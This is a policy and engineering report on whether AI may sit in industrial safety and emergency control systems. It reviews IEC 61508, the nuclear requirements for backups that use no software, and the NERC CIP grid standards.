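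The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on what the two systems share. It could arise as follows in 100 control failures:

- **A shared sensor, two failures.** A blocked tube leaves the pressure sensor stuck at 10 bar. The controller keeps heating the vessel, and the SIS reads the same sensor, so it never registers 14 bar.
- **A shared network, two failures.** A fault freezes the data, and both systems go on receiving the last normal reading. A complete loss of signal would be less dangerous, because a fail-safe SIS would then shut the process down.
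- **A shared engineering tool, one failure.** An engineer configures both systems from one workstation and enters the wrong measuring range, so both interpret 14 bar as 10.

An attacker with access to that workstation could do the same on purpose. Some nuclear regulators guard against shared software faults by requiring a backup that works on a different principle.

AI can introduce the same weakness into the control and trip systems even if they share no hardware. Models trained on similar data may share blind spots, and an AI assistant that drafts both the control logic and the trip logic could carry one misunderstanding of the process into both. This is a realistic possibility. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a set of slides for safety engineers, proposes AI assistants that look for conflicting assumptions in hazard analyses, help to classify equipment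 failures and turn safety specifications into machine-readable data. In the course text, Lundteigen used Microsoft's Copilot to help prepare a sample specification for a high-pressure reactor trip. A trip designed with such help can still operate without AI, but its independence then depends on how well people checked the design.

The third edition of IEC 61508, now close to publication, covers these links more fully. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for the software tools engineers use in development, and the hardware part gains requirements on common-cause failure.

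### A chemical plant with AI in one layer

The best-documented case of AI in a plant's ordinary controls is a test that Yokogawa and JSR ran on a distillation column at a JSR plant in Japan for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The AI used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and reward. The companies describe the test in Yokogawa (2022).

The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Conventional automatic control could not handle part of this job, so operators had been judging the valve positions and entering them by hand. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. The AI took over those valves in a closed loop for 840 hours. It had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies reported that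 staff basically only had to monitor it.

Engineers trained the AI in a simulator they had built from the plant's design information, rather than letting it experiment on the real column. They then checked its decisions against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also checked them against live data, asking veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the plant's control system only after these checks.

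The existing interlocks, which block or stop unsafe operations, stayed in place, and the control system worked alongside separate emergency shutoff and fire protection systems. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. The learning system therefore ran in the first layer of protection, with conventional equipment behind it, in line with the intent of the standards.

After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test resumed with the same AI model. In March 2023, after the system had controlled the column for almost a year, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it. According to Yokogawa (2023), the system had kept working despite seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and had cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. By then, Yokogawa had begun selling the technology as a service.

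These results, which the companies reported themselves, are good evidence that machine learning can do useful work in process control, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Yokogawa reported no problems during the year, but a control system that failed dangerously once every ten years on average would have about a 90% chance of getting through any one year without such a failure. Even a system that failed once a year on average would have more than a one-in-three chance. Neither announcement includes how often the interlocks or the emergency shutoff had to act, which would show how much the AI relied on them.

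If the AI were unavailable when the column restarted after an emergency trip, the operators would have to go back to setting the valves by hand.

### A ban, a warning and a burden of proof

Suppose an engineer wants to put machine learning inside the SIS itself, replacing the vessel's fixed 14-bar limit with a neural network that reads pressure, temperature and flow and trips the heating when it predicts a runaway reaction. If the standard banned AI, the engineer could not use the network, however strong the evidence for it. If the standard only rated AI "not recommended", the engineer could still use it after recording the reasons and persuading the assessor to accept them. If the standard instead set a burden of proof, the engineer could use any technique shown to have certain properties, but it would be difficult to show that the network has them.

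IEC 61508 rates AI for fault correction, meaning software that works out how to respond to a fault, as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The rating is a warning, and an engineer can try to justify going against it. Applying it to a neural network that decides when to trigger a shutdown takes some interpretation, because the rating only covers fault correction. Analog Devices quotes a passage from another part of the standard that allows AI to support supervisory actions in diverse channels of a system.

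Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition more strictly and writes that it does not permit AI at all. But the reasons given amount to a burden of proof, because they concern properties that a trained model has trouble demonstrating. Training data only imply what the model should do, so there is no explicit specification to check it against. Reviewers cannot inspect a network for design faults as they would ordinary code. It is too complex to verify fully, and it may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance declines over time. For most safety functions, this burden comes close to a ban in practice, although better verification methods could weaken it without any change to the standard's principles.

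The objection applies more to trained models than to older, symbolic AI, which follows explicit logic. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) explains that engineers can mostly check symbolic AI with standard methods. The techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings are hard to analyze, and trained models are usually black boxes.

Testing could in theory make up for this, but Ladkin describes statistical evidence for safety software as controversial, and the number of tests required may be one reason. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, the threshold for SIL 2, the engineer needs about 300 test demands without a failure. SIL 3 takes about 3,000. A real vessel that needs its trip once in ten years will never produce that many demands, so nearly all would have to come from a simulator. The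 simulator would also have to include the rare faults, and the engineer would have to restart the count after retraining the model.

Safety equipment can also make machine learning hard to use in practice. Lundteigen describes a certified safety controller from the manufacturer ABB whose programming tools restrict what engineers can write. For safety functions, one of its languages allows no loops or parallel execution, and the tools will not load a program that breaks certain rules. These limits make it hard to include a trained model, although ABB did not design them to exclude AI.

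Companies could still get around the standards. IEC 61508 doesn't cover a system that can reduce the risk to a tolerable level by itself and needs less than SIL 1 reliability to do so. A company could also add a learned monitor to a plant that already meets its safety targets and claim no risk reduction for it. The monitor might be useful, but it would lack the usual proof for a safety function, and staff might come to trust it anyway.

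### The new edition opens a narrow way in

Standards bodies have started to describe what evidence might be acceptable. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, slides for a standards committee, Mariani (2023) observed that engineers had little guidance on designing and verifying safe AI systems. To address this, the committee produced the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 as *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI-controlled system, and AI used to design safety functions.

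The report contains no requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts may take such documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice, so a company that ignored it could have to justify that decision after an accident.

For AI inside a safety function, Myklebust and colleagues present an arrangement adapted from the report. A trained model makes the decision, and further logic can restrict its output. A supervisory component compares the output with a range known to be safe and, if necessary, switches control to a simple backup, which is either a person or a system without AI. The supervisor may itself use AI, in which case the arrangement would not be an AI-free path. Flehmig proposes a human supervisor instead, to build trust. This might suit a slow process, but a person could not step in quickly enough for a trip required within a second.

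A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same three uses of AI and mentions no change of scope. The work was still some way from finished on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples.

The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this work. Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, an industry group, says it expects publication in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current. The new edition will not contain detailed rules for AI, and its draft software part only refers readers to outside guidance on the subject.

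The important change in the draft of Part 1 of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is to its scope, which sorts AI software into three classes taken from TR 5469. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards, and the new edition would apply to it directly. Class II needs additional methods, so the new edition would apply together with the requirements in TS 22440. Class III is AI for which nobody can yet identify adequate methods, and the scope does not cover it.

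Leaving out class III is not a ban either, but a manufacturer with a class III model would have no way to show that it conforms. A small network with a few inputs might qualify for class II, while a large language model almost certainly would not. Buyers will also need to check what a certificate covers, because a note in the draft allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs software of any class. A processor could therefore carry a SIL 3 rating while the model running on it had none.

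The railway industry is moving more cautiously. A planned amendment to a railway software standard would acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*.

### Should a learned model be allowed to trip the plant?

Supporters of machine learning in safety functions can point to the earlier debate over programmable controllers. Before the 1980s, safety systems used simple electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, Lundteigen recalls, many specialists objected that software was hard to understand and verify, was easy to change by mistake, and could contain faults that went unnoticed for years. Engineers developed better methods, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. Digital systems improved fault detection and could protect larger and more complicated plants.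 Permanently excluding neural networks might deny plants a similar improvement.

A fixed limit also misses some dangers. A reaction may begin to run away through a combination of small changes in temperature, flow and composition, long before the pressure reaches 14 bar. A trained model might recognise the pattern early enough for a gentle shutdown. Ladkin gives an example from aviation. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network in its flight controls, partly to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Such damage can vary in too many ways for designers to write a rule for each case. Yet Ladkin also shows that the architecture in TR 5469 does not fit this kind of adaptive control, so the guidance leaves out one of the more successful uses of AI in a safety-related system.

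The move from relays to programmable controllers is a weaker precedent for allowing machine learning in shutdown systems than it first appears. Programmable controllers became acceptable partly because engineers restricted the software enough to be able to check it, and they can still read a trip program line by line. Nobody can yet check a large neural network that way, and restricting one enough to make it equally transparent may remove the ability that made it attractive.

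The case for using machine learning in a shutdown function depends largely on whether a simple measurement can detect the danger. A self-driving car has no gauge that detects pedestrians, so some form of learned vision is hard to avoid. In the vessel, the danger is the pressure itself, which a sensor with a fixed limit detects reliably. Most of the shutdown functions this standard was written for resemble the vessel's, so the argument for replacing their fixed limits is weak.

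Replacing a working safety layer is also riskier than adding one. Ladkin recounts how an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software detected her but kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-installed automatic braking, and Uber's own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact.

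A learned model could instead run alongside the vessel's fixed limit, able to trip the heating but not to prevent a trip. Even a mediocre model might help. If it missed one dangerous event in five and failed independently of the SIS, the accident rate in the example without shared failures would fall from 0.0005 to 0.0001 a year. The drawback would be false trips, which interrupt production and force restarts that carry their own risks. Giving the model a veto over the fixed limit would make the vessel less safe, since a single error by the model could block a necessary trip.

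With this arrangement, staff could switch the model off and the 14-bar trip would still work, but only while the company kept the conventional function up to its original standard. If the model performed well for five years and managers began testing the old shutdown valve less often to save money, the valve would be more likely to fail when someone ordered the AI off.

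## Where have regulators required a backup that does not rely on software?

The industrial standards let a company argue for using software, or even a learned model, in its shutdown system. Nuclear regulators have been less willing to trust software. The EPR reactors at Hinkley Point C in England and Olkiluoto in Finland both have a backup protection system that contains no computer. In the United States, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a similar rule in 1992, dropped it within a year, and now apply a looser policy. For the electricity grid, Congress paid for research into analogue controls but required nothing of utilities.

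Regulators did not write these measures with AI in mind, but equipment without a processor cannot run an AI model. These measures are therefore the closest thing to a precedent for keeping a whole class of technology out of emergency controls.

### The American retreat from a software-free backup

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. Plants have several copies of it so that protection still works if one fails. With analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume that anything able to disable every copy would be a slow process such as corrosion, as the NRC explained when describing its method for analysing computer-based protection. But a hidden software defect is present in every identical copy, and the same plant conditions can trigger it in all of them at once.

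By 1991, NRC staff intended to require some diversity, such as a reliable analogue backup. *Policy, Technical, and Licensing Issues Pertaining to Evolutionary and Advanced Light-Water Reactor* (Taylor, 1993) reported a consensus among computer scientists and software engineers that safety-critical software should have a backup not based on software, because the reliability of even very good software is hard to quantify. The staff included such a backup in a draft policy in June 1992. After reactor vendors, the wider industry and the NRC's advisory committee commented on the draft, the requirement was weakened in stages.

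| Date | Whose text | Backup controls and displays for critical functions |
|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | Staff draft | Not based on software |
| April 1993 | Staff proposal | Safety-grade and wired in below as much of the software as practical, but simple digital equipment allowed |
| July 1993 | Commission decision | Independent of the safety computers and diverse from them; no safety-grade requirement, and hardwiring only as general guidance |
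| May 2023 | Commission decision | As in 1993, but the applicant may propose another approach if the plant is equally safe |

The staff's reasons for the first concession were to permit diverse digital equipment that the main system's defects would not affect and to keep the design from becoming too complex. According to NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, the Commission's reason for the second was partly consistency, since the policy already let equipment below safety grade serve as a backup elsewhere. The Commission also found the staff's wording too prescriptive.

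The NRC's policy still requires that operators be able to start five critical functions by hand from the main control room, at the level of the whole system, and see whether each is working. These functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, isolating the containment building and keeping that building intact. The displays matter too, because if emergency cooling starts only partly while the screen shows success, operators may need longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started, according to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance its reviewers now use.

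### What the policy now permits

Until 2023, if a shared software defect could disable a nuclear plant's safety function, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required the applicant to provide a diverse means (one not vulnerable to the same defect) of performing that function or a substitute for it. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed relaxing this requirement, and the Commission did so in 2023. An applicant may now show instead that other measures can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure would add little to the plant's risk. A new reactor could therefore lack a diverse automatic backup for an important function.

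The industry wanted the same flexibility for the manual controls. The staff refused, arguing that without independent controls a shared defect would leave operators unable to run the critical functions by hand. Applicants could already request exemptions case by case. The Commission allowed more flexibility than its staff had proposed. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), which gave the reactor staff the final text, allows an alternative wherever the design offers "a commensurate level of safety".

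The reviewers' guidance defines diversity more strictly. Two portions of a digital system count as diverse only if each can perform the safety function alone and they share no power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could defeat that function. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both. Read literally, the condition on tools would cover an AI assistant that wrote the code for both a protection system and its backup, even if neither contained any AI when it ran. The plant must also test each portion periodically.

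An applicant can avoid the need for diversity by testing a device with every possible combination and sequence of inputs, so that no hidden defect could remain. A simple logic device with ten on/off inputs and no memory has 1,024 combinations. A neural network that reads ten sensors, each with 1,000 distinguishable values, has 10³⁰, which would take about 32 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Large conventional programs can't be tested exhaustively either, so the guidance excludes complex devices in general from this exemption, though a very small learned model would qualify.

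All of this is guidance for reviewers, and an applicant may depart from it if the applicant can justify the difference. The NRC has leverage because the applicant needs a licence.

### Britain's non-computerised safety system

The EPR's designers, the French companies EDF and AREVA, originally offered Britain a reactor whose control and protection systems all ran on software. The same company had developed both technologies used in these systems, so a defect in one might well exist in the other. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) concluded that the systems were too complex, interconnected and alike to count as independent. The Finnish and French regulators had reached similar views, and the three published a joint statement.

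According to its review of the episode (ONR, 2024), ONR advised that a hardwired backup might be one solution but did not prescribe it, and knew from the Finnish plant that adding one would not take disproportionate effort. EDF and AREVA adopted one. The design of the French plant at Flamanville was further along, so there the companies instead duplicated some safety functions between the two existing computer systems. Regulators who agreed on the problem therefore accepted other solutions besides a software-free backup.

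EDF's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* describes a Non-Computerised Safety System meant to bring the plant to a stable, non-hazardous state after the total loss of every computerised control system. Four physically and electrically separate divisions compare signals over dedicated wires and, when necessary, automatically trip the reactor and turbine and start some of the emergency systems. Operators can take the remaining actions from a panel of conventional switches and indicators. The system must use a technology "that does not rely on computers to operate", and its power modules must be designed by a different organisation from the one responsible for the computers' power modules.

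The backup still has links to the computerised equipment. It reports its status to the ordinary control screens over a one-way link through a computerised gateway. More seriously, its sensor signals arrive through a pre-processing system that also serves the computers, so a fault there could give both false readings. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records a proposal to make the pre-processing diverse as well. The backup also needs electricity to send its final commands, so it has two power supplies in each division. Tests must cover the whole chain from the sensor or switch to the equipment it moves, although staff may block the last step while the plant is running.

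As part of the same settlement, EDF and AREVA also lowered the reliability they claimed for the computers, stopped network messages from entering the main protection system, and added manual controls of the highest safety class.

The hardwired backup at Hinkley Point was more expensive than expected. The developer has blamed British rules for some 7,000 design changes across the project. ONR accepts that the backup took substantial design and testing work, needed extra space and cooling, and required more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated. But it says the extra concrete for the control-system and ventilation changes was less than 2% of the main civil works as estimated during the design assessment. ONR's review is weak evidence about cost, because ONR was reviewing its own influence after public criticism and gave no cost for the backup itself. British law would have let the developer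 argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It never did so, which is somewhat better evidence because it had every reason to object.

The backup's designers wanted protection against accidental software defects, but a hardwired system also resists hackers, and ONR now considers that benefit compelling by itself. ONR has called a similar hardwired system in the Rolls-Royce small reactor design an exemplar for the same reason, while assessing how the company builds security into the design. AI could similarly give utilities another reason to keep such backups, because a backup installed against cyberattack would also keep working if someone ordered all AI off.

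### What nuclear regulators say about AI

No nuclear regulator considered here has banned AI from safety functions. The fullest joint statement is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). They write that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. They say engineers should use the simplest technology that will do the job, and that AI would be "very challenging to justify" where a failure would have very serious consequences.

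This is close to what the software experts told the NRC in the early 1990s, but the conclusion is softer. The regulators suggest surrounding the AI with conventional equipment that limits its outputs or handles its failure, and they expect better verification methods may come. The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance.

The existing US policy would apply to a neural network in a digital protection system as it does to other software. An applicant proposing one would normally have to provide manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same defect. As the policy is worded, those controls could include a different learned model if the applicant could show that the two would not fail together, so the policy does not guarantee a backup without AI.

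In 2024 the NRC assessed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient to accommodate AI. The remaining gaps listed by Nuclear Engineering International include guides that assume people carry out manual actions and periodic tests, and guides on safety-related software. Regulators' practical work on AI has mostly focused on uses other than the reactor trip. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an OECD project that took real-time plant monitoring as its first case, and the NRC is working with France and Germany on using AI to analyse text such as event reports.

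### How Ukraine restored power by hand

In the power grid's best-known precedent, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015 and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also corrupted the devices that carried commands to some of the substations, so operators could not close the breakers there remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks without normal remote control for a long time afterwards.

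Manual switching worked because the breakers still had local controls and the distributors had people who knew how to use them. Conditions were also fairly favourable. The transmission grid stayed live, so nobody had to attempt a black start, and the attackers had opened the breakers without destroying them. The case shows that hand operation can restore a local network within hours when the software is unusable, but it provides little evidence about a national grid that has gone dark or a utility that has cut its field crews since it automated.

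### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

US Senators Angus King and Jim Risch argued that Ukraine's outage would have been worse if its grid had depended less on manual technology. Their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. It set up a two-year pilot programme for national laboratories to work with volunteer energy companies to find weaknesses and study ways of isolating the most critical control systems. The Act expressly included analogue and non-digital controls, equipment built for a single purpose, and physical controls among the methods to study.

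The Act gave no agency new power to regulate, and it does not require any utility to keep a non-digital way of isolating or operating its most important equipment. It called for a working group to develop a national engineering strategy, which the Department of Energy published in 2022 as the *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*. The strategy encourages engineers to design equipment so that a cyberattack can do less harm, and to learn how during their training. This may improve future equipment, but the strategy is much more general than the original idea.

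Idaho National Laboratory had already developed a more specific method, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. An experiment that the laboratory ran in 2007 makes a good illustration. Researchers used digital commands to open and close a diesel generator's circuit breaker out of step with the grid, and the resulting forces wrecked the machine. A company worried about losing a large generator this way would go through four steps:

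1. **Choose the consequence.** The company picks the few events it could not tolerate, such as destroying a generator that would take a year to replace.
2. **Trace what the equipment depends on.** Staff map the controllers, networks, suppliers and people that could affect the breaker.
3. **Work out the attack.** The team assumes a capable intruder is already inside, and plans how that intruder would close the breaker at the wrong moment.
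4. **Remove the possibility.** If the team can, it changes the equipment so that the attack cannot succeed, for instance by adding an electromechanical relay that blocks the breaker from closing out of step.

An engineer could follow the same steps with a malfunctioning AI controller in place of the intruder, and would not need to predict why it malfunctioned, because the relay works the same way whatever sent the command. However, the relay prevents only one kind of damage and cannot run the generator once the AI is gone. A team also won't protect against any consequence it overlooks in the first step.

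### What would carry over to AI

The nuclear rules work largely because they are narrow. They cover five functions, few enough that engineers can build a second way of performing each and a regulator can check every one. A rule for AI could be similarly narrow, naming specific functions such as opening a data centre's supply breaker or starting a water company's main pumps by hand. The scope of California's abandoned ban, "critical infrastructure", is far too broad to check in this way.

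Licensing power also helps a regulator require such a backup. ONR could settle the architecture before construction, when changing it was cheapest, whereas its French counterpart had to accept a different solution at Flamanville because the design was already advanced. The Energy Department's strategy carries no comparable power over anyone. Most substations and waterworks are also already built, with equipment from many suppliers, so a rule for them would more often have to accommodate existing designs, as at Flamanville.

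The analogy between a reactor and a grid or water supply fails in several places. A reactor's backup has to reach a stable state and hold it until the computers are working again, but it does not have to generate any electricity. A backup for a grid or water supply would also need some functions that restore service, which are harder to perform with a few switches.

The nuclear test is also relative, since it depends on whether a backup is likely to fail for the same reason as the main system. A backup built on a very different model could pass that test and still have to be removed if the order covered all machine learning.

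An inspector can establish fairly easily that a cabinet contains no computer. Showing that a computer contains no learned component is harder, because a trained model and an ordinary program can run on the same chip, and a supplier's update can replace one with the other. A ban on software would avoid this difficulty, but it would also exclude the digital relays that protect much of the modern grid, most of which use no AI. That may be an acceptable trade for a rule people can check if the ban covers only a handful of functions, but applying it across a whole grid would mean removing reliable equipment.

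## What do North American grid security standards say about AI in control systems?

North America's grid security standards do not mention or ban machine learning. NERC writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them in the United States. Unlike the Energy Department's engineering strategy, they are mandatory. Their rules on network access, staff vetting and software changes make some uses of AI difficult. But a utility could follow every rule and still have AI operating its circuit breakers, with no tested way to operate them without it.

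### How a CIP duty arises

A utility starts with CIP-002, the standard for identifying and rating equipment. It determines which of its facilities belong to the bulk electric system (BES), roughly the transmission lines, substations and larger power plants connected at 100 kilovolts or more. It then identifies the computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes and groups them into BES Cyber Systems. The CIP requirements apply to these systems.

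The 15-minute test would cover a model that opens a breaker but not one that predicts when the breaker's battery will need replacing. Utilities may not count backups when they apply the test, so a hand-operated lever beside the breaker doesn't exempt the model that opens it. This stops a utility from using a neglected backup to escape regulation, but a utility that maintains a good backup gets no relief under CIP-002.

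| Rating | Typical facilities | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | The most important control centres | The full set |
| Medium | The largest substations; control centres for 1,500 megawatts or more of generation | Most of the same, with fewer where a system has no outside network connection |
| Low | Everything else in the bulk system, usually including black-start generators | A shorter list, in CIP-003 |

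Most BES Cyber Systems are rated low impact, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). The order approved stronger rules for these systems. Utilities will have to check the identity of remote users, protect passwords in transit and detect malicious communications. None of these rules restricts what kind of software may run on the systems.

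The ratings are based on how much damage a facility's loss could do to the bulk grid, not on whether people need the facility to stop an AI system or to recover afterwards, so a black-start generator can rate low. Local distribution lines and large electricity users such as data centres are outside the standards. The breaker that cuts power to a data centre may therefore not be subject to any CIP requirements, depending on who owns it and where it connects.

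### Four standards that make AI harder to use

CIP-005 requires a utility to draw an electronic perimeter around its networked high- and medium-impact systems. Traffic may cross only at designated points and for a documented reason, and the utility must block everything else by default. People who connect from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in at least two ways. An AI product that depends on its maker's cloud needs a documented opening in the perimeter, which is an obstacle, but a model running on a server inside the perimeter does not. The identity rule is a poor fit for AI agents because it covers only sessions that a person starts, not exchanges between programs.

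**Personnel access (CIP-004).** Employees and contractors need security training and a background check before they get electronic access to most of these systems. The utility must authorise their access according to need, review it periodically and remove it promptly when they leave. An AI agent has no criminal history to check, so a utility cannot vet it the way it vets an engineer. If the agent acts through an engineer's account, the logs may not show which of them did what. CIP-004 also covers access to sensitive information about the systems, so an engineer who uploads a network diagram to a chatbot may be giving the chatbot's provider access that the utility never authorised.

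**Configuration baselines (CIP-010).** For each high- and medium-impact system, the utility keeps a baseline that records the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source programs with their versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Staff need authorisation to change any of these, and must check that the change has not weakened the system's security. On high-impact systems, they must also test the change beforehand and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. A product updated every week would require a lot of this work, which favours models that rarely change.

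**Supply chain (CIP-013).** When a utility buys equipment or software for these systems, it must follow a plan for managing security risks from the vendor. The plan covers matters such as how the vendor will report security incidents, disclose known weaknesses and let the utility verify that software is genuine. A young AI company may struggle to satisfy a cautious buyer. However, utilities do not have to renegotiate existing contracts, so CIP-013 gives them little control over AI features that vendors switch on in products the utilities already own.

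### From recommending to acting

Suppose a transmission company with a high-impact control centre buys an AI model to help manage voltage. When voltage drops, operators can raise it by closing a breaker to connect capacitor banks. The company gives the model more authority in four stages.

| Stage | What the model does | What CIP requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Office study | Reads a one-way copy of grid data and suggests settings for the next day | CIP-005 controls on the outgoing link; CIP-004 controls if the vendor can see sensitive system information |
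| 2. Live advice | Recommends to the operator which capacitor bank to connect now | A judgement under CIP-002: could wrong or missing advice harm the grid within 15 minutes? If so, the stage 3 duties apply |
| 3. Approved action | Sends the command to the breaker after the operator clicks "approve" | A place inside the perimeter (CIP-005), cleared administrators (CIP-004), a baseline (CIP-010) and purchasing checks (CIP-013) |
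| 4. Automatic action | Sends the command by itself | The same as stage 3 |

CIP adds no duty when the company stops requiring the operator's approval. The rating depends on what the software could do to the grid, and the software could already send commands at stage 3, so the rating doesn't change. If removing the approval step takes only a changed setting, with no new program, port or patch, the CIP-010 baseline stays the same too, and the company could go from advisory to closed-loop AI without breaching that standard.

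The company would still have other reasons to be careful, since NERC's operating standards hold it responsible for keeping voltage within limits, whatever software it uses. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, an article from a grid-security consultancy, recommends that utilities reopen their access or change-control decisions whenever they change a step that requires human approval. It also suggests keeping a record of who signed off. The advice is sensible, but no CIP standard contains it.

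### When the vendor changes the model

The voltage model is now at stage 4, and its vendor retrains it. If the vendor ships the retrained model as a new version of the program, the version number in the baseline changes and the CIP-010 process begins. The company authorises the update, tests it, verifies that it came from the vendor and installs it.

The vendor might instead replace only the file that holds the model's learned values and leave the program's version number unchanged. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the utility may have nothing to install. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model without touching the CIP-010 baseline, and that the utility's change process may never register the update. For example, the old model might have connected a capacitor bank only after voltage had fallen 5%, while the new one does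 so at 3%. The breakers would then operate more often, and in a disturbance the model may push the voltage too high. An auditor comparing the system with its baseline would find nothing wrong.

CIP-013 does not reliably close this gap, because the notices it covers concern security incidents and weaknesses, not model retraining. The company could write its own rule and record a digital fingerprint of the model file to detect any substitution. This works for a file on the company's own server, but for a model in the cloud, the company has to rely on what the vendor tells it.

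Even for a properly recorded update, the tests in CIP-010 are meant to confirm only that the change has not weakened security controls such as the perimeter. An updated model could therefore pass while being much worse at managing voltage than the version it replaced.

If the new model performs badly, operators will want to switch it off and control the voltage another way. CIP-009, the standard on recovery plans, requires the company to be able to restore its more important computer systems after a failure. The company could meet that requirement by reinstalling the model from a backup, and it does not have to show that it can control the voltage without the model.

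### AI in NERC's plans

NERC examined AI in real-time grid operations in a November 2024 white paper, which included a survey. The paper argued that operators should have the final say, which corresponds to stage 3 in the voltage example, but it did not argue for keeping AI out. The white paper is not binding, and two years later, giving operators the final say is still not a CIP requirement.

In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), published in January, NERC set out to compare the standards with emerging risks. A NERC presentation, *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), lists AI as an example of these risks, but none of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. The most urgent ones are to require stronger identity checks for remote access to low-impact systems, protect grid data on public telephone and data networks, and speed up work on standards for cloud services.

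The industry survey behind the Roadmap helps to explain this. Respondents ranked attacks on AI tools 18th of the 21 risks that Buchanan lists, well below supply-chain attacks, ageing equipment and weaponised drones. The ranking deserves little weight because NERC received 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The survey also dates from July 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI agents. It covered people attacking AI tools, so it doesn't show how worried utilities are about an AI system's own mistakes or about depending on it.

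The Roadmap's broader findings matter more for emergency controls. Most of the operational technology on the bulk grid now falls outside the high and medium ratings, and the share inside is still shrinking. For most of this equipment, CIP therefore does not require utilities to keep the kind of baseline that might reveal a new AI component. NERC also warns that many utilities send control signals over lines leased from telecommunications companies. CIP-012, which protects data in transit, covers only links between control centres, so it does not protect the line from a control centre to a substation. A utility could remove all AI from its own equipment and still send an "open breaker" command through a carrier's network that AI helps to run.

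### What FERC's auditors found

FERC staff audit several utilities and generating companies each year and publish the general lessons without naming the companies. Their latest report, *2026 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*, came out on 13 October 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to CIP. The companies generally controlled these tools but differed in how they managed the tools' access. Staff tied the finding to the parts of CIP-004 on granting access, revoking it and protecting sensitive information.

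FERC's examples of what it calls "super intelligence" tools are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which are general-purpose assistants. Using an assistant to summarise documents is very different from having a model operate a breaker, so the finding is good evidence that AI is present in regulated environments but only weak evidence that it is present in the controls themselves. The audited companies were also too few to show how common the tools are across the industry.

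In the same report, auditors found affiliates and contractors that controlled power plants for several companies from a single place. Together the plants met the medium-impact threshold, but each company had considered only its own plants and rated itself low-impact. For example, four companies with 500 megawatts each would have a combined 2,000 megawatts, above the 1,500-megawatt threshold. FERC did not connect this problem with AI, but it could matter more as AI spreads. An AI service that ran plants for many small owners could create the same problem, and a single faulty update would then reach all of those plants at once.

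The report creates no new duties. The previous year's edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), states that staff's views do not bind the Commission.

New York State has given 12 electric, gas and water utilities until 16 November 2026 to report every use of AI in their operations and how they govern it, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that the regulators see the increasing use of AI to manage utilities as a new risk to critical infrastructure. Such an inventory can include the distribution equipment and low-impact systems about which CIP audits reveal least. It would be most useful to emergency planners if it also recorded what stops working when each AI tool is off.

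### Alrich's case against AI agents

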